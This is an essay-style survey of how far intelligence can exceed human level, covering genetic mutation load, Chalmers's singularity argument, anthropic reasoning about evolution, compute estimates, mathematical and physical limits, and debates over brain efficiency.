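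Machines escape some of these compromises. For example, a computer can work on two tasks at once by running two copies of a program. The compromise between detail and understanding may be harder to escape. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general concepts because they can communicate so little at a time. On this argument, a machine that takes in everything might never need such concepts, and so might not develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give AI models human concepts to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

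### Harmful mutations and people beyond any yet born

Everyone's genome also contains faults that natural selection has not removed, which geneticists collectively call the mutation load. *Where genotype is not predictive of phenotype* reports an estimate that a typical person carries about 100 variants that stop a gene from working, and has about 20 genes with neither copy working. A typical person also carries another 281 to 515 variants that probably damage a protein. According to *Human Knockout Carriers*, each person carries the equivalent of one or two variants that would each kill anyone who inherited it from both parents.

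For some time, it was unclear whether this load lowers intelligence. A 2014 paper, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no link between the number of rare variants people carried and their cognitive ability, but it weighted every variant equally and its method missed many of them. Later work looked at which genes the variants affect. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, studied 76,783 British adults without schizophrenia and found that damaging variants in genes that tolerate damage badly were associated with lower cognitive ability. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, also from 2026, similarly reports that the more strongly natural selection acts against breaking a gene, the more a broken copy tends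 to lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

So even outstanding minds probably have faults. Katja Grace argued that, because such faults are possible, we can learn little from similar brains about how hard it is to design a better one. The physicist Stephen Hsu uses the faults to argue that people could be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, supposes that inherited differences in intelligence come from about 10,000 genetic variants, most of them harmful, whose small effects add up. The number of these variants that people carry would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √10,000, or 100, so about two thirds of people would be within 100 variants of the average. Hsu places the mathematician John von Neumann at perhaps six standard deviations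 above average. Someone with the better version at all 10,000 places would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

In Hsu's more detailed example, each harmful version has a frequency of 10 percent, so an average person carries 1,000 of them, and one standard deviation is about √1,000, or 32. Removing all 1,000 would therefore gain about 32 standard deviations, not 100, which is still more than five times as far from average as von Neumann. The figure of 10,000 variants is also uncertain, because Hsu based it on a signal smaller than the statistical noise. The general picture of many variants with small effects has held up better. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* reports that by 2023 geneticists had found nearly 4,000 places in the genome with small effects on cognitive function.

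Hsu's extrapolation depends on a weak assumption, that the effects of variants keep adding up. He has a good reason to expect this among existing people, because harmful variants are rare and any particular two that interact seldom occur in the same person. But in his example nearly everyone carries between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, and he extrapolates down to zero. Even if intelligence rises steadily as the number falls from 1,100 to 900, it could level off long before the number reaches zero.

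Hsu answers with the record of plant and animal breeding. More than 100 generations of selection have separated high-oil from low-oil maize by 32 times the original standard deviation, with no sign of the variation running out. But the oil content of a seed is much simpler than intelligence. His other example, egg laying, is less encouraging than he makes it sound. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month and farm chickens almost one a day, but a hen needs about 25 hours to form an egg, so breeders have nearly reached a limit that they can't pass by adding up small genetic effects.

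Nobody knows what else would change along with intelligence. According to the 2023 paper, cognitive function shares much of its genetics with physical and mental health. Some of this overlap may be helpful, since removing a harmful variant could improve both intelligence and health. But individual genes can also have mixed effects. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the ε4 variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes diarrhea less common in childhood and may protect the developing brain.

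Even if only a third of the smaller figure is within reach, that would still put a person with a brain made of ordinary neurons well beyond von Neumann. Hsu's argument is therefore decent evidence that human genius is not the limit, even for biology, but programmers can't learn from it how to build such intelligence.

### What machines gain from being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. AI systems already have each advantage in part, but the larger claims about superintelligence tend to rely on the parts they don't have yet.

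| Advantage | What AI systems already do | What remains an expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Read several books in seconds | Sense and act in the physical world at comparable rates |
| Processing speed | Write much faster than people speak | Do nearly all intellectual work orders of magnitude faster than people |
| Memory | Memorize large parts of the internet | Keep track of everything relevant to a project lasting years |
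| Copying | Run as many identical copies as the hardware allows | Divide a hard problem well among millions of copies |
| Shared learning | Combine what many copies learn during training | Pass on lessons from daily work to every copy as they arise |
| New hardware | Run on any sufficiently powerful computer | Move between computers in the middle of a task |

Copying is the machine advantage least like anything in biology. The owner of a copy can also stop it, store it and restart it later. But a thousand identical copies share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people.

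Copies of an AI system can share their experience, but Genewein and colleagues note that a recording of another system's experience may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, a recording of a driver who always brakes at a certain corner doesn't show what would have happened without braking, or whether the driver had seen something outside the camera's view. So copies may still have to try some things for themselves, however many recordings they pool.

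### What machines pay instead

An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, as much as 35 brains, and large models need several. But the same chips can serve many users at once, so a page of text may take only a modest amount of energy. Genewein and colleagues still count energy as a possible disadvantage of digital machines, because analog computing, which represents numbers with continuously varying physical quantities, could in principle use less.

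Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. A brain, by contrast, needs as much food as it did 10,000 years ago. But the estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and more capable systems may need much more computing power.

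Machines also need far more data than people. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that a person has to learn everything in under a million hours. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from the same year, on more than 400 billion tokens. A person who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for a million hours would hear about 9 billion words, roughly one forty-fifth of that number.

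Griffiths thinks that evolution explains part of the difference, because it gave people useful expectations about the world before they learned anything. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would have died before seeing that many. He also thinks that human limits shaped how we solve problems. Computers have worked out how to solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, but the solutions fill a huge table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet.

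Needing more data may be only an expense for a company with plenty of money and text, but it is a handicap where nobody can collect more. Griffiths's examples are particle physics, cosmology, and programs that have to adapt to a new user before the user gives up on them.

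## Does evolution show that building intelligence is easy?

Evolution is an unthinking process, yet it produced a brain that can do physics. The philosopher David Chalmers took this as evidence that people will manage to build intelligent machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), he distinguishes three levels of machine. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Most writers set a much lower bar for superintelligence.

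### Chalmers's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers deliberately allows wide margins, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

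Evolution supports only the first premise. It produced human-level intelligence without miracles or foresight, so people can probably produce it too, and much faster, because they can think ahead. Anyone who rejects this has to say that evolution had supernatural help, relied on something engineers can't reproduce, or was extraordinarily lucky.

For the second premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because improving the process of conception doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behavior, isn't extendible either, because a more accurate simulation is only more like the original. But learning algorithms usually are, because programmers can improve them or run them for longer.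 Chalmers thinks that AI will either come from an extendible method or help people find one. (Whether a method that learns from human writing can go past human level is a separate question.) The third premise rests on Good's idea that each machine designs a better one, and Chalmers admits that it could fail if each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their existing ability to create intelligent systems. It may be circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, such as a loss of interest or a government ban. The definition is narrow because if it covered anything that prevented superintelligence, the argument would amount only to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. If the right algorithms are too hard to find,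 the first premise is false, because that difficulty does not count as a defeater.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, and AI companies are now discussing a mild one. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied the next month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He sees drawbacks in using text prediction as the measure but agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Such limits could delay Chalmers's sequence even if all his premises are true.

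### What our own existence can tell us

The serious possibility is that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument needs a further premise, that human-level intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Our existence doesn't establish this, because every evolved civilization will find that evolution produced it, however rarely that happens. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life. The inhabitants of those few planets would still see that evolution had succeeded, and nobody would be on the others to notice that it had failed. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

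How much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence matters to engineers because it suggests how hard intelligence is to design. If intelligence evolves easily, there are probably many workable designs that can be reached through a series of small improvements. If it almost never evolves, workable designs may be rare and isolated, and an engineer could search for a very long time without finding one.

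How much we can learn from our own existence depends on how one observer among many should reason, which philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom discuss two rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

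An example shows how much the rules differ. Suppose that intelligence evolves on either one in ten planets with life or one in a trillion, and that both hypotheses seem equally likely at first. If the universe has 10^15 planets with life, there are 10^14 civilizations if intelligence is common and 1,000 if it is rare, so somebody exists in either case.

Under SSA, what counts is the share of observers who would see what we see, namely that intelligence evolved on their planet. That share is 100 percent on both hypotheses, so the odds don't change:

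common : rare = (1 × 100%) : (1 × 100%) = 1 : 1

Under SIA, we also multiply by the number of observers. If all civilizations are the same size, this gives

common : rare = 10^14 : 10^3 = 100 billion : 1

Someone who began by thinking the common hypothesis a million times less likely would still end up favoring it by 100,000 to 1.

Under SIA, we count only observers whose evidence matches ours, and we see no sign of aliens. If one living planet in ten had produced a civilization, one of those civilizations might have settled Earth before humans evolved. SIA may therefore favor some intermediate difficulty over the easiest hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom still conclude that SIA leaves a negligible chance that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

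That is a very strong conclusion to draw from almost no biological evidence, and SIA leads to others that are harder to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must, under SIA, become certain that we live in one. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, is fairly sympathetic to the rule anyway. But a claim about engineering shouldn't depend on SIA if we can avoid it, so we should also ask what the evidence shows under SSA.

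### Crows and octopuses

Under SSA, we can still learn from things on our planet that observers could have existed without. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which a civilization's ancestors don't need. Suppose we start with two equally likely hypotheses, that echolocation evolves on 1 percent of inhabited planets and that it evolves on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

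Intelligent animals outside our line of descent are evidence of the same kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Since evolution reached this level several times, getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's probably doesn't take extraordinary luck.

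But all these animals share whatever luck their common ancestors had. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so for all we know they were extremely unlikely. Such a shared inheritance is easy to overlook. For example, eyes developed in many separate lines and look very different, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

A crow's brain might also work in a way that does not scale up to human ability. Similarly, a chess program can beat every human at chess, but programmers can't easily adapt it to anything else. No other line of animals has reached human ability. This is weak evidence that the step from clever animals to people is hard, because the first species to take it may prevent a second from doing so, and humans have driven many species extinct. But because no other line has taken that step, crows and octopuses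 provide little evidence about it.

### How many lucky steps?

The timing of evolution gives some information about that step. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter thought it suspicious that intelligence appeared so late in the time available. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence could be almost anything, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to the time a planet stays habitable. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that intelligence evolved on Earth in time by luck.

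However, the same timing suggests that Earth did not need to get lucky many times. In an example from the economist Robin Hanson, someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear about it only if they succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that usually takes 100 hours and one that usually takes a million years will both have taken about the same time, perhaps 15 minutes. You can't tell from the times how hard the hard locks were, but you can estimate how many there were, because many hard locks would have used up nearly the whole hour.

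Call an evolutionary step hard if it would usually take longer than the whole habitable life of the planet. In the simplest model, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence took 4.4 billion, the share of successful planets that finish at least as early as Earth is

(4.4 / 5.5)^n = 0.8^n

For seven hard steps this is 21 percent, the figure Hanson calculated. For twenty it is about 1 percent, and for a hundred about two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps. A few steps spread over billions of years would typically be hundreds of millions of years apart, so two of them would be very unlikely to fall within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

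The model limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so even a single step between apes and humans could have been almost impossibly unlikely. Language is an obvious candidate if, as Skalse suspects, it accounts for most of the gap. Shulman and Bostrom judge that under SSA the evidence gives the evolutionary argument "perhaps moderate support". That seems fair for the evolution from worm-level to crow-level intelligence, but too generous for the evolution from there to human intelligence.

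### The computation needed to repeat evolution

A more literal version of the argument says that, if all else fails, engineers could run evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what that would take. They started with insects, which by weight dominate animal life on land, and generously gave each one as many neurons as a fruit fly:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons

Another factor of ten allows for all other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. They then supposed that the computer simulates a billion years of evolution in one year, so every second it has to simulate a billion seconds of activity in each neuron. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a very simple model. More abstract models might take only one, and the most detailed ones about 10^10. Multiplying these figures gives between 10^34 and 10^44 operations a second.

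Shulman and Bostrom print the lower figure as 10^31 operations a second, which looks like a slip, because they also say that even a century of hardware improvement would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10^16 operations a second, and at their rate of a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century would bring it almost exactly to 10^31. With the lower figure corrected to 10^34, the whole year-long run would take 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations, since a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds.

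Engineers could surely produce intelligence with less computation than natural selection used. Much of natural selection, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, had nothing to do with intelligence, and lethal mutations kept recurring long after they had first killed their carriers. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding these inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. But their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, and it assumes that one planet is enough. If intelligence evolves on only one in a trillion planets with life, repeating evolution without guidance would require simulating something like a trillion planets, which adds 12 orders of magnitude.

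Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in her 2020 draft report on biological anchors. She wanted to predict when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she used several biological quantities as guides, or anchors. The evolution anchor is the computation that all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average animal was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose few hundred neurons perform about 10^4 operations a second, and that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time. A billion years is, very roughly, 10^16 seconds, so the total is

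10^21 animals × 10^4 operations/second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

This is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent in her forecast. Another of her anchors was the computation a brain does in a single human lifetime. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs 10^24 operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which is 10^17 times less than evolution.

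### What recent models used

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's December article, that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. It adds that some of these models set new performance records. The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the number includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. In the thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

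Even ten times more computation would hardly matter, because the evolution anchor is 10^15 times larger than 10^26. The figure for one human lifetime is only 100 times smaller than 10^26. Developers have therefore used a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution needed to produce people who can prove new theorems and write large programs, and have built systems that can do both.

Engineers aren't necessarily 10^15 times more efficient than evolution, though. Evolution started without any examples of intelligence, whereas Claude learned from an enormous record of what evolved minds had already worked out, including languages, mathematics and computer programs. Much of the work behind Claude's abilities was therefore done by human brains and the evolution that produced them, and the 10^26 figure doesn't include that work. Kaplan credits the low figure to rapid progress in algorithms.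 But some of that progress may be better ways to learn from the human record, and nobody knows how much computation the same algorithms would need without that record.

Some of what the models can do doesn't come from predicting text better. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes the gains to reinforcement learning. But all three models had learned from human writing before reinforcement learning began, so we can't infer from their scores what it would achieve alone.

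The two totals also count different things. The figure for evolution includes every animal that ever had neurons, even those in lines that died out. Anthropic's covers only the training of one finished model, not the failed experiments and earlier models its engineers learned from. Including that work would not close the gap. Ten million H100 chips running at full speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations, and the evolution anchor is still hundreds of billions of times larger. More importantly, evolution produced whole people, who can learn a job over months and find their way around an unfamiliar kitchen. Current models still fall short of people in some respects, and nobody knows how much more computation the missing abilities will take.

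The models' borrowing from evolution doesn't matter for predicting what engineers can do, because the human record exists and anyone can train on it. Borrowing even offers a way around Shulman and Bostrom's objection. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through an extraordinary accident, engineers can learn from the results without repeating the accident. Chalmers relies on a similar point in his reply to critics, where he gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role and puts more weight on brain emulation. Engineers who want to copy a brain need one to study, but it doesn't matter how unlikely it was to evolve.

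The evolutionary argument was more useful in 2010, when, by Chalmers's account, no one had come close to finding the right algorithms and the brain was the only working example of general intelligence. Today's models are more direct evidence that people can build machines with many human abilities. Neither the brain nor its evolution can show how far beyond human intelligence engineers could go, since evolution has not, as far as anyone knows, produced anything more intelligent than a human being.

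## How far above human level can intelligence go?

The room above human level depends on the task. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw when both players play correctly, so even a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old. In other tasks, the best human performance is far below what is possible. The room above human level is easiest to measure in tasks with a clear standard of success.

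### Games, matrices and weather

Checkers leaves almost as little room. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost only a handful of games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta used computers to prove that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A better player than Tinsley could set more traps for weak opponents but could not beat a perfect one.

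Chess turned out to have plenty of room above human level. No person has ever had a rating as high as 2900, while lists of chess programs put the best of them at about 3600. People and programs mostly play in separate pools, so the gap of 700 points is only approximate. If it is right, the Elo formula gives a person rated 2900 an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017

or fewer than two points from a hundred games.

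Chess programs also have a ceiling. Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a player could play chess optimally by following every line of play to the end of the game. He thinks the universe might contain enough matter for a computer that could do this for chess, but probably not for Go. Nobody knows exactly how far today's chess programs are from perfect play. But they draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so organizers of computer tournaments often start them from positions that favor one side. If perfect chess is a draw, as most experts believe, the best programs may have little left to gain against strong opponents.

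Sometimes a proof can set a limit on how well any intelligence could do a task. A matrix is a table of numbers, and AI programs spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 multiplications, n for each of the n^2 entries in the answer. Mathematicians ask how low the exponent can go for very large matrices. It can't go below 2 because, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain, any method must write down the n^2 entries. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

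Progress later became very slow. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the record exponent from 2.37287 to 2.37286. Alman and Li (2026) gave 2.371339 as the best result to date and noted that researchers often conjecture that the true value is 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka explained it the same month in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two separate checking programs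 accepted the rebuilt proof.

For matrices with a million rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes 10^18 operations. The best human exponent gives about 1.7 × 10^14, and the new exponent of 9/4 gives about 3 × 10^13. The room above human level in this problem was about 0.12 in the exponent, and AI has closed that gap. However, the exponent leaves out constant factors, which matter a great deal at the sizes people use. A future AI can't improve on 9/4, but can still design faster chips and better methods for ordinary matrices.

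Weather forecasting has a different kind of limit. Machine-learning models have improved forecasts in recent years, but the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is worthless. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would allow about ten more doublings, or 20 more days of useful forecasts. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real gain is much smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. If the first improvement in detail added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, halving each time, all the improvements together would never add more than ten days. The usual estimate of the limit is about two weeks. A superintelligence could get closer to it than today's forecasters, but it still couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular day three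 months from now.

### A score for general intelligence

Perfect performance is much harder to define in science or in running a company. The Legg-Hutter measure at least defines a best possible score for general intelligence. It adds up an agent's expected rewards over all tasks, with the reward on each task running from 0 to 1. Simpler tasks count for more, because each extra bit in a task's description halves its weight.

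Suppose there were only three tasks, described by programs of one, two and three bits, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that did the simplest task perfectly, got half the reward on the next and failed the last would score 1/2 + 1/8 + 0 = 0.625, and no agent could score more than 0.875. With all the tasks included, the weights still add up to no more than 1, as long as no program is the beginning of another, so no agent can score more than 1.

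Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI reaches that maximum. Its hypotheses are all the worlds that a program can describe, and at the start it gives simpler worlds more weight. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, using the weights to average over all the hypotheses.

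AIXI might face a lever that sometimes pays out. One hypothesis, ten bits long, is that the lever pays out at random half the time. Another, twenty bits long, is that it follows a complicated pattern. The random hypothesis starts with 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight, but the pattern's relative weight doubles each time it predicts the result correctly. After ten correct predictions the two have equal weight, and after twenty the pattern has 1,024 times as much. AIXI therefore doesn't infer a complicated pattern from a few chance results, but it accepts one once there is enough evidence. It also experiments only when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later.

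Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is best on average. A specialized program can beat it on a narrow set of tests, and AIXI is guaranteed to do better only when the tests are broad enough. They also note that AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with the procedure that trains a language model, not with a model already trained on internet text.

Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest description of a world requires determining which programs eventually stop, and no program can do that in every case. Computable approximations exist and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain in score. Much of the gap between people and AIXI is therefore beyond the reach of any machine, which fits Skalse's suspicion that human reasoning is respectable compared with what can be computed.

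The score also depends on the programming language used to describe the tasks. Changing the language changes the length of each description by at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists usually ignore. But a difference of 20 bits changes a task's weight by a factor of about a million. People would score much better with a language that describes everyday human problems briefly than with one that describes those problems at length.

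Hutter doubts that people are near the top of the scale, and sees no good argument that we are close to the limit even for biological minds. But he can't rule it out, partly because behavior that looks irrational often makes sense once you know what the person wanted. He also warns against reading too much into the scale's maximum of 1. On a test where the score is the share of problems solved, going from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts failures from ten in a hundred to one. In a competition, an even smaller difference could decide who wins.

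### What physics and logic rule out

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to any superintelligence. They fall into six groups:

| Limit | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | A signal needs at least 40 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter, and a given amount of matter and energy can store and process only so much information |
| Real time | A five-year drug trial takes five years unless a good enough simulation can replace it |
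| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Ignorance | No instrument measures everything with perfect precision |
| Computational complexity | For some problems, the work may grow explosively with the size of the problem |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

The limits that fundamental physics sets on computation are extremely high. In a report on the brain's computing power for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram, one-liter computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second. An H100 chip performs about 10^15. But the memory of Lloyd's computer would look like a thermonuclear explosion, so engineers will run out of workable designs long before they reach his limit.

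Computational complexity is a more immediate obstacle. Suppose the best method for some scheduling problem takes 2^n steps for n jobs. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more jobs in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes this kind of argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He admits that rules of thumb often give good answers without solving the worst cases, but argues that for some problems even the best rule of thumb will do badly.

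But many limits of this kind are still conjectures. Nobody has proved that the best-known hard problems lack a fast method (the P versus NP question). Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how quickly the work must grow as problems get larger. In the matrix result, by contrast, the true limit turned out to be higher than most researchers expected.

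Logic limits people as much as machines. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute something that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with unlimited time and memory. He reasons that a quantum computer can simulate any physical system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take exponentially longer. More intelligence could then reduce the time or memory a calculation needs, but it couldn't make an uncomputable problem computable.

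Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from their list of limits whether a superintelligence could cure aging, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1750.

### How efficient is the brain?

One physical limit might show how much better than a brain a machine could be. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

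E = k · T · ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, which is 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. A bit can be in either of two states before a computer erases it and only one afterward. The computer becomes slightly more orderly, so its surroundings must become at least as much more disorderly, which takes heat. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is

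1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

Carlsmith calculates that a brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

That is 70,000 times more than even the high estimate of 10^17 operations a second for the brain. But this doesn't show that the brain wastes nearly all its energy, because an erasure is not a brain operation. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, multiplying two 8-bit numbers on current digital designs takes 512 erasures, so 20 watts would be enough for only about 10^19 such multiplications a second. But a computer that keeps enough information to run each step backward needs almost no erasures, however long the calculation. One operation can therefore require hundreds of erasures or none. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an old bridge nearby, which would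 be little help if the old bridge turned out to be made of steel.

Carlsmith reports that a typical nerve signal in the cortex uses at least ten billion times as much energy as kT, the quantity in Landauer's formula. But the signal has to travel along a fiber and reach perhaps a thousand other cells, which is much more than erasing one bit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, says the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near Landauer's limit. He points out that most of the disorder the brain generates comes from work such as keeping cells alive.

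Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that Landauer's minimum is the wrong standard, because random heat would flip a bit that used only that much energy about half the time. He estimates that a reliable bit needs about one electronvolt, some 50 times the minimum. Brains and chips also consist mostly of wiring, and he estimates that an ordinary wire loses about one electronvolt for every nanometer a bit travels. By his figures, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt, and its synapses need about the same. He concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

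Cannell was disputing Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after it matches the brain's efficiency, whereas on Cannell's view most of the possible improvement will have been made by then.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes his main steps. The paper points out that even a very reliable bit needs to lose only Landauer's minimum energy, because a suitable device could recover the rest. On that basis, multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs no more than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000. Moving information also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

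Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover that energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He doubts that anyone will soon build practical computers that recover it. Both sides can be right, because the brain may be close to the limit for the kinds of computer people know how to build and still be very far from the limit set by physics.

Even if Cannell is right, a less efficient machine can do more than a brain by using more power. A 100-megawatt data center uses as much power as five million brains. If its hardware were a hundredth as efficient as a brain, it could still do as much computing as 50,000 brains. Cannell considers an AI that needs a kilowatt in the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, and says the extra power would hardly matter because human workers cost so much more than the energy they run on. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the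 AI's electricity would cost $2.40 a day. He also denies, in the discussion of *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, ever thinking that humans were near the maximum possible intelligence.

More computing power doesn't automatically produce better thinking. Walsh illustrates this with Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess.

### Is there one thing to have more of?

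Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he challenges anyone to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is bad at most other things. Kelly thinks minds, like machines, involve trade-offs, so no single AI will do everything better than people. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can do every physical task better than an average person.

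He is right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but superintelligence doesn't require one. We can compare an AI with the best mathematician, the best programmer and the best lawyer separately. The trade-offs between abilities are also less severe for machines. A squirrel's skull limits the size of its brain, but a data center can run a chess program alongside a language model without making the model worse at law.

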